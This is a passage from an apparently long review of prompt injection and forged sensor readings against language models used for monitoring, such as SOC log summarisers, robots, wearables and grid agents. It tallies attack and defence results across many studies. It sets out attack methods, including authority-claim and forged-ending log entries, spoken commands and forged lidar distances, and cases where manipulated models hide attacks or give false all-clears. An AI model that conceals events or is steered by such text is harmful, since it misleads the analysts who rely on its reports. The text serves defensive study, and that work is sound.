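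The paper reports tests of five standard kinds of injection on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini. Text designed to extract earlier parts of the prompt worked on all three, and a direct order worked on Claude and Gemini. The paper does not give the number of attempts for each, and one of its charts is inconsistent with its table of results. It also does not report whether any injection made the model hide a problem.

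A false label doesn't always mislead a model. *What's on My Network?* (2025) tested whether models could identify household devices from network data. In one example, somebody had labelled a Ring doorbell as a smart plug, but the model still identified it as Ring hardware from other data, including the servers it contacted. A cold-store record with only a name and a temperature would give a model much less to check the name against.

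Cameras and microphones are sensors too, and software that transcribes signs or speech can pass an attacker's words to a model. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) played synthetic spoken commands to the speech-recognition stage of a simulated robot. The model controlling the robot, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, followed the attacker's commands in 29 or 30 of 30 runs for each of three recordings. It followed the command in one recording even though transcription had destroyed the formatting meant to make the text look like an instruction.

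### Forged distances on a robot

Dorzhiev also tested a channel that carries only numbers. The simulated robot's laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object in 360 directions. Software groups these distances into eight sectors, such as front and rear-left, keeps the shortest distance in each, and writes a description of the surroundings. The robot's controller puts that description in the system prompt, among the developer's instructions.

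The attacker's program sent forged distances ten times a second in place of the real ones.

| Distances sent to the software | Description the model received | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 metres in every direction (baseline) | All sectors clear | Moved forward |
| 0.3 metres in front, 3.5 metres elsewhere | Front close, others clear | Turned left |
| 0.3 metres in every direction | All sectors close | Stopped |
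| 3.5 metres in front, 0.3 metres elsewhere | Front clear, others close | Stopped |

Dorzhiev ran each of the three forgeries 30 times on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and all 90 runs produced the result the attacker wanted. The robot's injection filter scanned only user messages, so it missed the forged readings. Scanning the system prompt would probably not have helped, since the description contained only a plausible account of a room.

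The 100% success rate is less alarming than it sounds, because turning away from an obstacle is the right response if the obstacle exists. Dorzhiev writes that a perfect score is expected when the controller never checks its readings against anything else. Only the last forgery produced a questionable decision, in which the robot stopped although the description said the way ahead was clear. The model also ran at a setting that made its answers nearly repeatable, so the 90 runs are closer to three tests than to 90.

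The attacker needs access to the robot's internal messaging system, which by default doesn't check who sends a message. Somebody with that access could drive the robot directly. Dorzhiev acknowledges this but argues that forged readings are harder to detect, because the robot's commands match its recorded surroundings. An investigator would see in the log that the robot had correctly stopped for an obstacle.

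All three forgeries invented obstacles, but an attacker who wants to mislead a monitoring system usually wants to hide something. If a wall stood in front of the robot and the attacker sent readings that showed a clear path, the model would receive the same description as in the baseline run, in which it moved forward. This suggests that it would move forward toward the wall.

Forged sensor readings differ from the concealment in the shop's log, where the model received the SQL but left it out of its summary. When an attacker forges a reading, the evidence may never reach the model, and its summary can accurately describe false data. Better resistance to injected instructions would not help against this.

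### Activity recognition from motion sensors

In *AegisAgent*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied systems that describe data from wearable motion sensors in words and ask a model what the wearer is doing. They warn that an attacker could make a fall look like normal walking. Hiding the fall would be serious if the system was supposed to call for help.

They assume a powerful attacker who knows the model's internal parameters and can change the sensor signal, the written description or the whole prompt. An attacker who can change the whole prompt doesn't need to forge a reading. The sender of a web request controls a few fields and usually doesn't know the model's parameters.

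The 15 attacks include conflicting instructions and false examples, but also random noise, slow drift in the signal and replacing words with synonyms. An attack counted as successful if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so mistaking standing for sitting counted the same as missing an emergency. Attacks succeeded in 59.0–63.5% of cases without the paper's defence and 27.2–41.5% with it, depending on the model and system.

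The paper lists the same undefended rates for all five activity-recognition systems, so those figures probably reflect the four models that chose the final labels much more than the systems themselves. In a separate experiment, the attack targeted a system that generates artificial motion data to train a classifier, so it corrupted the classifier before it was used to monitor anyone. Accuracy on one dataset fell from 92% to 53%.

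Wang and colleagues also rated the harm of the wrong answers from 1 to 5. On this scale, false data did more harm than injected instructions. Noise and drift in the signal averaged 3.55, compared with 3.00 for changes to the prompt and 2.70 for changes to the description. But the paper does not report how often an attack hid a fall, and the models mostly had to recognise everyday activities such as walking and standing.

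### A prompt with five numbers

Jamshidi and colleagues designed an intrusion detector for a gateway, a small computer that connects IoT devices to a wider network. A conventional machine-learning classifier monitors the traffic, and the gateway contacts a language model only when the classifier detects something suspicious. The prompt, at most 1.2 kilobytes long, contains five normalised numbers (processor use, memory use, delay, energy use and the classifier's anomaly score), a stock description of the suspected attack, and instructions. The language model returns a type of attack, a severity, a confidence score and advice.

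The paper claims that such compact, normalised prompts give attackers less opportunity for prompt injection. This is plausible, because the prompt includes no browser name, user name or other text written by an outsider. But the researchers tested the system only against traffic floods, password guessing and port scanning, not against prompt injection. The system also checks that each prompt arrives unaltered, which would detect tampering on the way to the model but not a measurement that was false to begin with.

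An attacker can still influence the numbers. A slow attack that barely loads the processor would produce readings that look normal, and the model never sees an attack that the classifier misses. If the classifier picks the wrong type of attack, the prompt describes that type to the model as context. The system also rejects any answer with a confidence below 0.60. The paper allows uncertain cases to be sent to a person or filtered out. If they are filtered out, the operator might get no explanation of an anomaly the classifier found.

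Removing the attacker's words also removes evidence, just as dropping a flagged log entry does. Given only five measurements, the model could not report the shop's SQL injection unless the classifier had already identified it.

### Tests closer to monitoring

Results from robots and wearables show that false data can pass through a model unchallenged, but they don't measure how often a model that summarises alarms would miss one, because the tasks differ. A robot's controller selects its next move and an activity recogniser selects a label, while an alarm summariser must select which of many events to report to an operator, and may have past readings and other sensors to compare.

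In a second experiment on their electricity system, Raval and colleagues added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten hourly steps. The system's estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. Three models each wrote an explanation at every step, and none of the 30 explanations suggested that the data might be wrong. At the last step, GPT-4o's explanation described the resulting increase in generation as a "routine response" to rising demand.

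This is evidence that a false reading can produce a reassuring report, but the test made the false readings hard to detect. The system's average error was already 403 megawatts, so the forged readings were only moderately unusual. Each explanation covered a single step, which hid the pattern over time. Raval and colleagues prompted the model to explain why the system had acted and to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics. They did not try a larger error, a prompt that asked for anomalies, or a simple statistical detector, so any reasonable alarm may also have missed what the models missed. They also didn't test whether the explanations would mislead an operator.

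*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested an industrial maintenance agent on simulated aircraft-engine data. A conventional program predicts how many flights an engine has left, and Qwen3-14B decides whether to maintain it now, inspect it or do nothing. Small changes to the sensor data made healthy engines look worn out. When the prompt included the decision rule, these changes led to a harmful decision in 54% of the cases where one was possible. Adding a document that explained the strange readings as an instrument fault raised this to 67%. Even without an attack, the model departed from the correct decision in 41% of cases.

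Those attacks caused false alarms. The researchers also calculated, without running the language model, how often an attacker could hide a failing engine. If the only check was that the prediction fell within a fixed range, an attacker could make the engine look safe at 15.1% of the points where it was close to failure. A check based on the engine's own history reduced this to zero, because an engine's remaining life can't rise between one flight and the next. Even with this check, an idealised attacker who changed the readings gradually could cause false alarms at 63.8% of the points where the engine was healthy, because each accepted reading shifted the history that the check relied on.

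Comparing sensor readings with an independent model of the physical process can also expose forgeries. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) combined language models with a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real process, on water treatment data. With either of two language models, the system raised alarms during all four attacks, including one with spoofed sensor readings, and none in the normal periods around them. The cold store could more simply compare the thermometer's readings with the compressor's power use, provided the attacker could not forge both.

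For control rooms, *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents in power grids, cites NRT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn attacks on language-model operators. For buildings, *SmartBench* (2026) tests whether models notice abnormal combinations and sequences of device states in smart homes. The researchers made these abnormal cases by editing normal ones, and the benchmark doesn't test whether an attacker can hide faults from a model. No published test seems to have given a model forged readings or injected device names, had it summarise a building's alarms, and counted the alarms it left out.

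## What defences have been shown to do

Researchers have tested more defences for text logs than for sensor readings, but most of the figures come from small or older models and fixed sets of attacks. In the shop's case, a defender could clean the browser name before the model reads it, restrict what the model may write or do, compare the summary with the SIEM's alerts, or rely on an analyst to notice the mistake.

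### Marking, scrubbing and fixed outputs

Pandey and Bhujang repeated their attacks on gpt-4o-mini with three defences. With *marking*, the program wraps each log field in tags that name it, and the developer states in the system prompt that field values are untrusted data. *Scrubbing* adds to marking by replacing suspicious wording with a placeholder. *Fixed output* uses marking without scrubbing and restricts the answer to a set form, such as one of three labels or one of three pre-written recommendations. This prevents the model from writing its own reassurance, but it can still choose the reassuring option.

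Averaged over the three tasks and four kinds of injected text, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence, 17.3% with marking, 13.2% with scrubbing and 11.8% with fixed output. The researchers did not test scrubbing and fixed output together, so it is unknown whether their gains would add up.

Marking helped labels most. It cut the success rate of authority claims against the classifier from 68% to 15%, but forged endings still corrupted 75% of summaries. Tags may be a weak defence against forged endings because these endings imitate a boundary themselves.

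Two of the added defences made some attacks more successful. Fixing the output format raised the success rate of authority claims against the classifier from 15% back to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model has already read the claim by the time the format applies, and that a choice between two answers pushes doubtful cases towards "benign". Elsewhere, however, they list "suspicious" as a third option. Scrubbing raised the success rate of plain orders against summaries from 5% to 15%. They don't explain this increase, but removing the most obvious wording might make the rest of an order look less like an attack.

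### What the average hides

Half of each average comes from plain orders and orders disguised as encoded data. Those rarely or never worked even without a defence, so an attacker would have no reason to use them.

Counting only authority claims and forged endings leaves six attack success rates, two for each of the three tasks. With no defence, they are 68%, 17%, 49%, 96%, 34% and 39%, an average of 50.5%. With fixed output, they are 33%, 16%, 24%, 38%, 20% and 10%, an average of 23.5%. The defence still removes a little over half of the successes, but the remaining rate is about twice the published 11.8%.

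Even that figure is based on an attacker who alternates between the two kinds. The last three columns of this table are based on an attacker who uses whichever kind works best on the task.

| Defence | Average, all four kinds | Average, authority claims and forged endings | Best attack on labels | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 50.5% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
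| Marking | 17.3% | 33.2% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking and scrubbing | 13.2% | 22.5% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking and fixed output | 11.8% | 23.5% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Fixed output has the best overall average, but scrubbing does better in the worst case. An attacker who picks the most effective kind of text still succeeds against 38% of summaries under fixed output and 35% under scrubbing. Scrubbing also does better against labels, which succeed 22% of the time, compared with 33% under fixed output. It has a worse overall average only because it does worse against plain orders.

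Each rate is based on 120 attacks, so the gaps between 35% and 38% and between 20% and 21% could easily be chance. The difference between 17% for marked labels and 33% for fixed ones is less likely to be. A SOC that uses only labels would have done best with marking alone, but one that uses summaries would have needed more than marking.

An outside attacker may not know whether a SOC's model writes labels or summaries, so the average success rate across tasks matters. Over the three tasks, authority claims succeeded about 26% of the time under either scrubbing or fixed output, while forged endings succeeded 19% of the time under scrubbing and 21% under fixed output. The shop's attacker, who posed as the security staff, therefore used the method with the higher average success rate. A request could also combine the two methods, but the study didn't test this.

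The tests with defences, like those without, included no clean run and gave no results for harmless entries. A defence may therefore have looked effective partly because it made the model label more entries malicious, whether or not they were.

### Layers of defence

Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, prompt hardening (wording the instructions so that they are harder to override) and output validation. The combination cut the attack success rate on the LogInject benchmark by 90.4%, to 8.4%. These figures fit the most vulnerable model, which had a success rate of 88.2% without defences. A fall from the 83.4% average to 8.4% would be a reduction of 89.9%.

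The 8.4% success rate covers all four of the benchmark's aims. If each aim had an equal share of the attacks, the success rate for concealment could be anywhere from zero, if none of the remaining successes were concealments, to 33.6%, if all of them were. The upper figure is about the success rate of the best attack on gpt-4o-mini's defended summaries. The true rate could be towards the higher end, because a program can check an output for a planted link or address far more easily than for a missing event. Filters that judge log entries one at a time can also miss text that an attacker spreads over several entries.

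A stronger filter can use a full language model instead of a small classifier. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) put such a filter between a SOC's model and the logs. For each request, a model judges whether the log text only describes a security event or contains instructions from an attacker. If the text passes, the SOC's model analyses it, and a third call screens the answer for personal data and details of the internal network.

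The filter was tested on 200 hostile entries and 1,000 harmless lines from public log collections. Without the filter, the model caught 25.0% of the hostile entries when asked directly to classify the entries. With the filter, 94.5% were caught and one harmless line was blocked.

The hostile entries came from three public collections of harmful requests, which developers use to test whether chatbots refuse them. The researchers wrapped these requests in log formatting and disguised some of them. The 94.5% figure therefore shows that the filter detects harmful requests inside logs. A note saying that the shop had approved a test contains no harmful request. It describes an event, and the filter is instructed to let event descriptions through.

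The filter also adds delay. On one desktop-class machine, the median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because a request that passes needs three model calls in sequence. A SOC with 5,000 alerts a day would keep that machine busy for nearly 20 hours. When the researchers used a small, fast model first to decide which requests needed the full filter, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the system caught only 58% of the hostile entries.

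### Isolating untrusted text

Another approach assumes that some malicious text will get past filters, and limits what that text can affect. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. The last column of the table applies each design to log summaries, which the paper does not discuss.

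| Design | How it works | Effect on a log summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | It can start a search but cannot summarise what the search finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads outside data | Injected text cannot add a command but can change the summary |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns an answer in a strict form, and software combines the answers | Injected text can corrupt only the answer about its own entry |
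| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the untrusted text, and a model with tools handles the results only as named placeholders | Injected text never reaches the model that can act but can still corrupt the wording |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the data | The program can count and filter entries without a model reading them |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes text from the prompt once the model no longer needs it | Dropping the browser name removes the note, along with any evidence in that field |

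Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for these designs by explaining how they work in ten case studies, and they report no attack rates. The case closest to a log summary is a shopping assistant that reads product reviews. A seller might plant an instruction in a review to praise one product or discredit another. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each review and reports only on fixed points, such as whether the price is good, so the planted text can't affect how other reviews are read. It can still get its own review rated highly, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept because the seller could have got the same result by writing a glowing review.

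That reassurance does not apply to logs. The shop's attacker wants to corrupt the verdict on their own entry, which map-reduce still allows them to influence. An honest entry would not have the same effect, because the attack only works if the request contains the SQL.

Isolation would still stop some attacks on log summaries. A forged ending in one entry couldn't make the model ignore later entries, and text split across several entries would never be combined in one prompt. But no model would process the entries together. Many of Canale's simulated attacks look harmless one event at a time, so a strictly isolated summariser might miss more of them even when no attacker is trying to mislead it.

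Templates can also protect specific facts. For a tool that compares job applicants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that one model write a sentence with blanks while isolated models find the values to fill them. In a log summary, an ordinary program could copy the source address into its blank from the field the server wrote. That would have prevented the false addresses in LevelBlue's demonstrations, but the model could still leave an event out of the summary.

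Sieve, the system in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), applies a version of the code design to logs. A model works out the log's format from a sample of lines and writes a program that reads the whole log. Entries outside the sample can't influence the model, and the program applies the same rules to every entry. But the sample may include lines written by an attacker, which departs from the strict form of the design. The paper acknowledges that a carefully written line could lead the model to produce plausible code that passes the safety checks but returns wrong results. Such code could, for example, leave out every entry from one address. The paper suggests generating the program several times and comparing the results, or having a person review it before it runs on important logs.

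Koutidis and colleagues let the model propose only a few kinds of step, such as blocking an address, stopping a process or disabling a user account. Ordinary software checks the details and builds the command from a template. In a live exercise, the model sometimes picked an imprecise target or drifted from the intended action, and the software caught these errors before a command went out. This design would block the planted commands that *LogJack* measured. It can't prevent an attack from being concealed, because the model can always propose no action.

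### Alerts that the model cannot close

A SOC can also let some alerts bypass the model. In the first three runs of Canale's redesigned pipeline, only 25 of the 127 detected attacks depended on the model, and Gemini 4 lost none of them.

As a harder test of this arrangement, Canale replaced Gemini 4 with a weaker model, Qwen3-4B, trained for one round on labelled alerts. The small model hid 15 of the 25 attacks it was able to hide. The SOC still saw 112 of the 127 attacks, because the model could not hide the other 102. After a second round of training it hid none of the 25, but analysts got 10.2 false alarms a day, compared with 5.8 with Gemini 4.

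The rule that a model must state at least 90% confidence before closing an alert had no effect on Qwen3-4B, which gave 90% for every answer because its training examples all contained the same confidence figure. With Gemini 4, the rule stopped the model from closing alerts about four attacks across the three runs and added 2.5 false alarms a day. A limit based on the risk score is more dependable because the detectors calculate that score before the model reads anything.

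The design of the detectors mattered more than either limit. In one simulated run, analysts could still see 37% of all attacks when Gemini 4 received alerts from a simpler fusion stage, and 67% when it received them from the redesigned one, which tends to raise several alerts per attack. The number of false alarms was the same in both cases.

Under this arrangement, a high-severity SQL injection alert at the shop would reach an analyst whatever the browser name contained. This would take up the analyst's time, because Elastic's rule for such requests is noisy. The arrangement also protects only against attacks that the rules detect, and Canale's rules missed most attacks of unfamiliar types.

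### Checking the summary against the alerts

Some defences check the model's finished output. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any benign verdict, but they didn't test this. The models Canale tested had to list the events they relied on, and never cited one that was missing from the evidence. A program that only checked that cited events existed would therefore have approved every verdict, including those that dismissed real attacks.

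A stricter program could reject a benign verdict based on a field the attacker wrote. In the shop's log entry, the only evidence for the "approved test" is the browser name, which the attacker wrote. A SOC can list in advance which fields outsiders write. The same restriction could strengthen AIDA, the triage framework by Tsegai and colleagues, which can dismiss an alert when there is positive evidence that it is harmless. The attacker might respond by giving the model a reason to cite something the server wrote, such as the normal status code.

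Citations support what a summary includes but don't reveal what it omits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this point about product recommendations, where quotations from reviews can justify the chosen product without showing why the model didn't choose the others. To find omissions, a program needs a separate list of what the summary should contain, such as the SIEM's alerts.

Suppose the shop's SIEM gives the summariser 500 numbered entries from one night, and its rules have raised alerts on 12 of them. The model must cite the entry number of every event it describes. A short program then finds any alerted entries that the summary doesn't cite and attaches their original log lines to it. This *reconciliation check* doesn't use a language model that injected text could manipulate. The table shows four possible outcomes.

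| What happens | Alerted entries | Alerted entries cited in the summary | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out the shop attack | 12 | 11 | The program attaches the attack |
| The model leaves out the attack and two false alarms | 12 | 9 | The program attaches all three |
| The model cites the attack but calls it an approved test | 12 | 12 | The program attaches nothing |
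| The attacker varies the SQL so that no rule fires, and the model leaves out the attack | 11 | 11 | The program attaches nothing |

The check in the second row reduces both the omissions an attacker causes and those the model makes without interference, so a SOC doesn't need to tell them apart.

The third row needs a further comparison. The model could label each event it cites, and the program could attach every alerted entry that the model had labelled harmless. But most alerts are false alarms. If 11 of the 12 were false, and the model correctly labelled those harmless but was tricked into labelling the twelfth harmless too, the program would send all 12 to the analyst and save no triage work. A SOC could limit this comparison to its most serious rules, which would make it similar to Canale's policy.

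The program cannot fix the failure in the fourth row, because the attack is among 489 entries without an alert, which the program never checks. An analyst who read 20 of those entries at random would come across it about 4% of the time. A second, independent detector, such as one that flags unusually large responses, might give the program more entries to check, but the program would still miss any attack that neither detector flagged.

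### Whether analysts notice a false all-clear

Most proposed defences end with a person reviewing the output, but no published study seems to have tested whether analysts notice when a log summary wrongly reports that nothing happened. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres and found that their concern was shifting from false alarms to attacks missed through over-reliance on language models. These interviews record opinions, so they can't show how often analysts would miss an attack this way.

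The closest measurement comes from email. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product with 167 outside security analysts, each of whom judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the AI agent's verdicts and reasons, a control group worked without AI, and a third group got the emails in the agent's order without knowing it. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono, who works at Microsoft, changed its verdict on one malicious email in each queue to "not malicious" and supplied a plausible reason.

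About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the false verdict missed the malicious email (46%), compared with about 9 of the 52 without AI (17%). A false alarm from the agent made much less difference. Analysts who saw one wrongly confirmed it 54% of the time, while the control group misjudged the same emails 48% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

Microsoft's product automatically closes emails that the agent judges safe. Bono concludes that showing them to analysts would bring little benefit, since analysts mostly agree with the agent. The benefit depends on how often the agent is wrong. If the agent recognises 80 of 100 malicious emails, the accuracy Bono assumed for the less favourable scenario, analysts confirm 88% of those 80, or about 70. The product would close the other 20 unread. If analysts read them, they would catch 54%, or about 11, bringing the total to 81. Analysts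 without AI caught 79% of malicious emails.

Review therefore recovered about half of the agent's false all-clears, but required reading every email. An attack designed to produce false all-clears would create more of them, so automatically closing the cases the agent clears would be a worse policy than it looks when the agent makes only ordinary mistakes.

The trial used no injected text, and a reason written by an attacker might be more or less convincing than Bono's. The analysts also knew from the instructions that "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time, so they had good grounds to trust the one that was wrong.

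Evidence from a working SOC provides little information about this kind of error. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafts verdicts on tickets. In all seven cases where the companion and the analyst reached opposite conclusions, the companion had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one of the seven was a clear error by the companion. Analysts evidently do overrule the companion, but these seven tickets would not include any false "benign" draft that an analyst accepted.

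Analysts can repair omissions when they have read the source. Kramer and colleagues asked Google analysts to correct Gemini's drafts of incident summaries after reading each ticket. The analysts reported adding missing details to at least a moderate extent in 32 of 75 drafts, and correcting factual errors to that extent in 33. Two other analysts preferred the corrected drafts to the original human summaries 77% of the time. Some participants found the fact-checking mentally taxing.

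The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. Bono's analysts had to open only one email to check a verdict. To check a claim that the shop's traffic was routine, an analyst would have to search 500 log entries with no sign of which one mattered. Analysts would therefore probably catch a false log summary less often than the 54% who caught the false verdict on an email.
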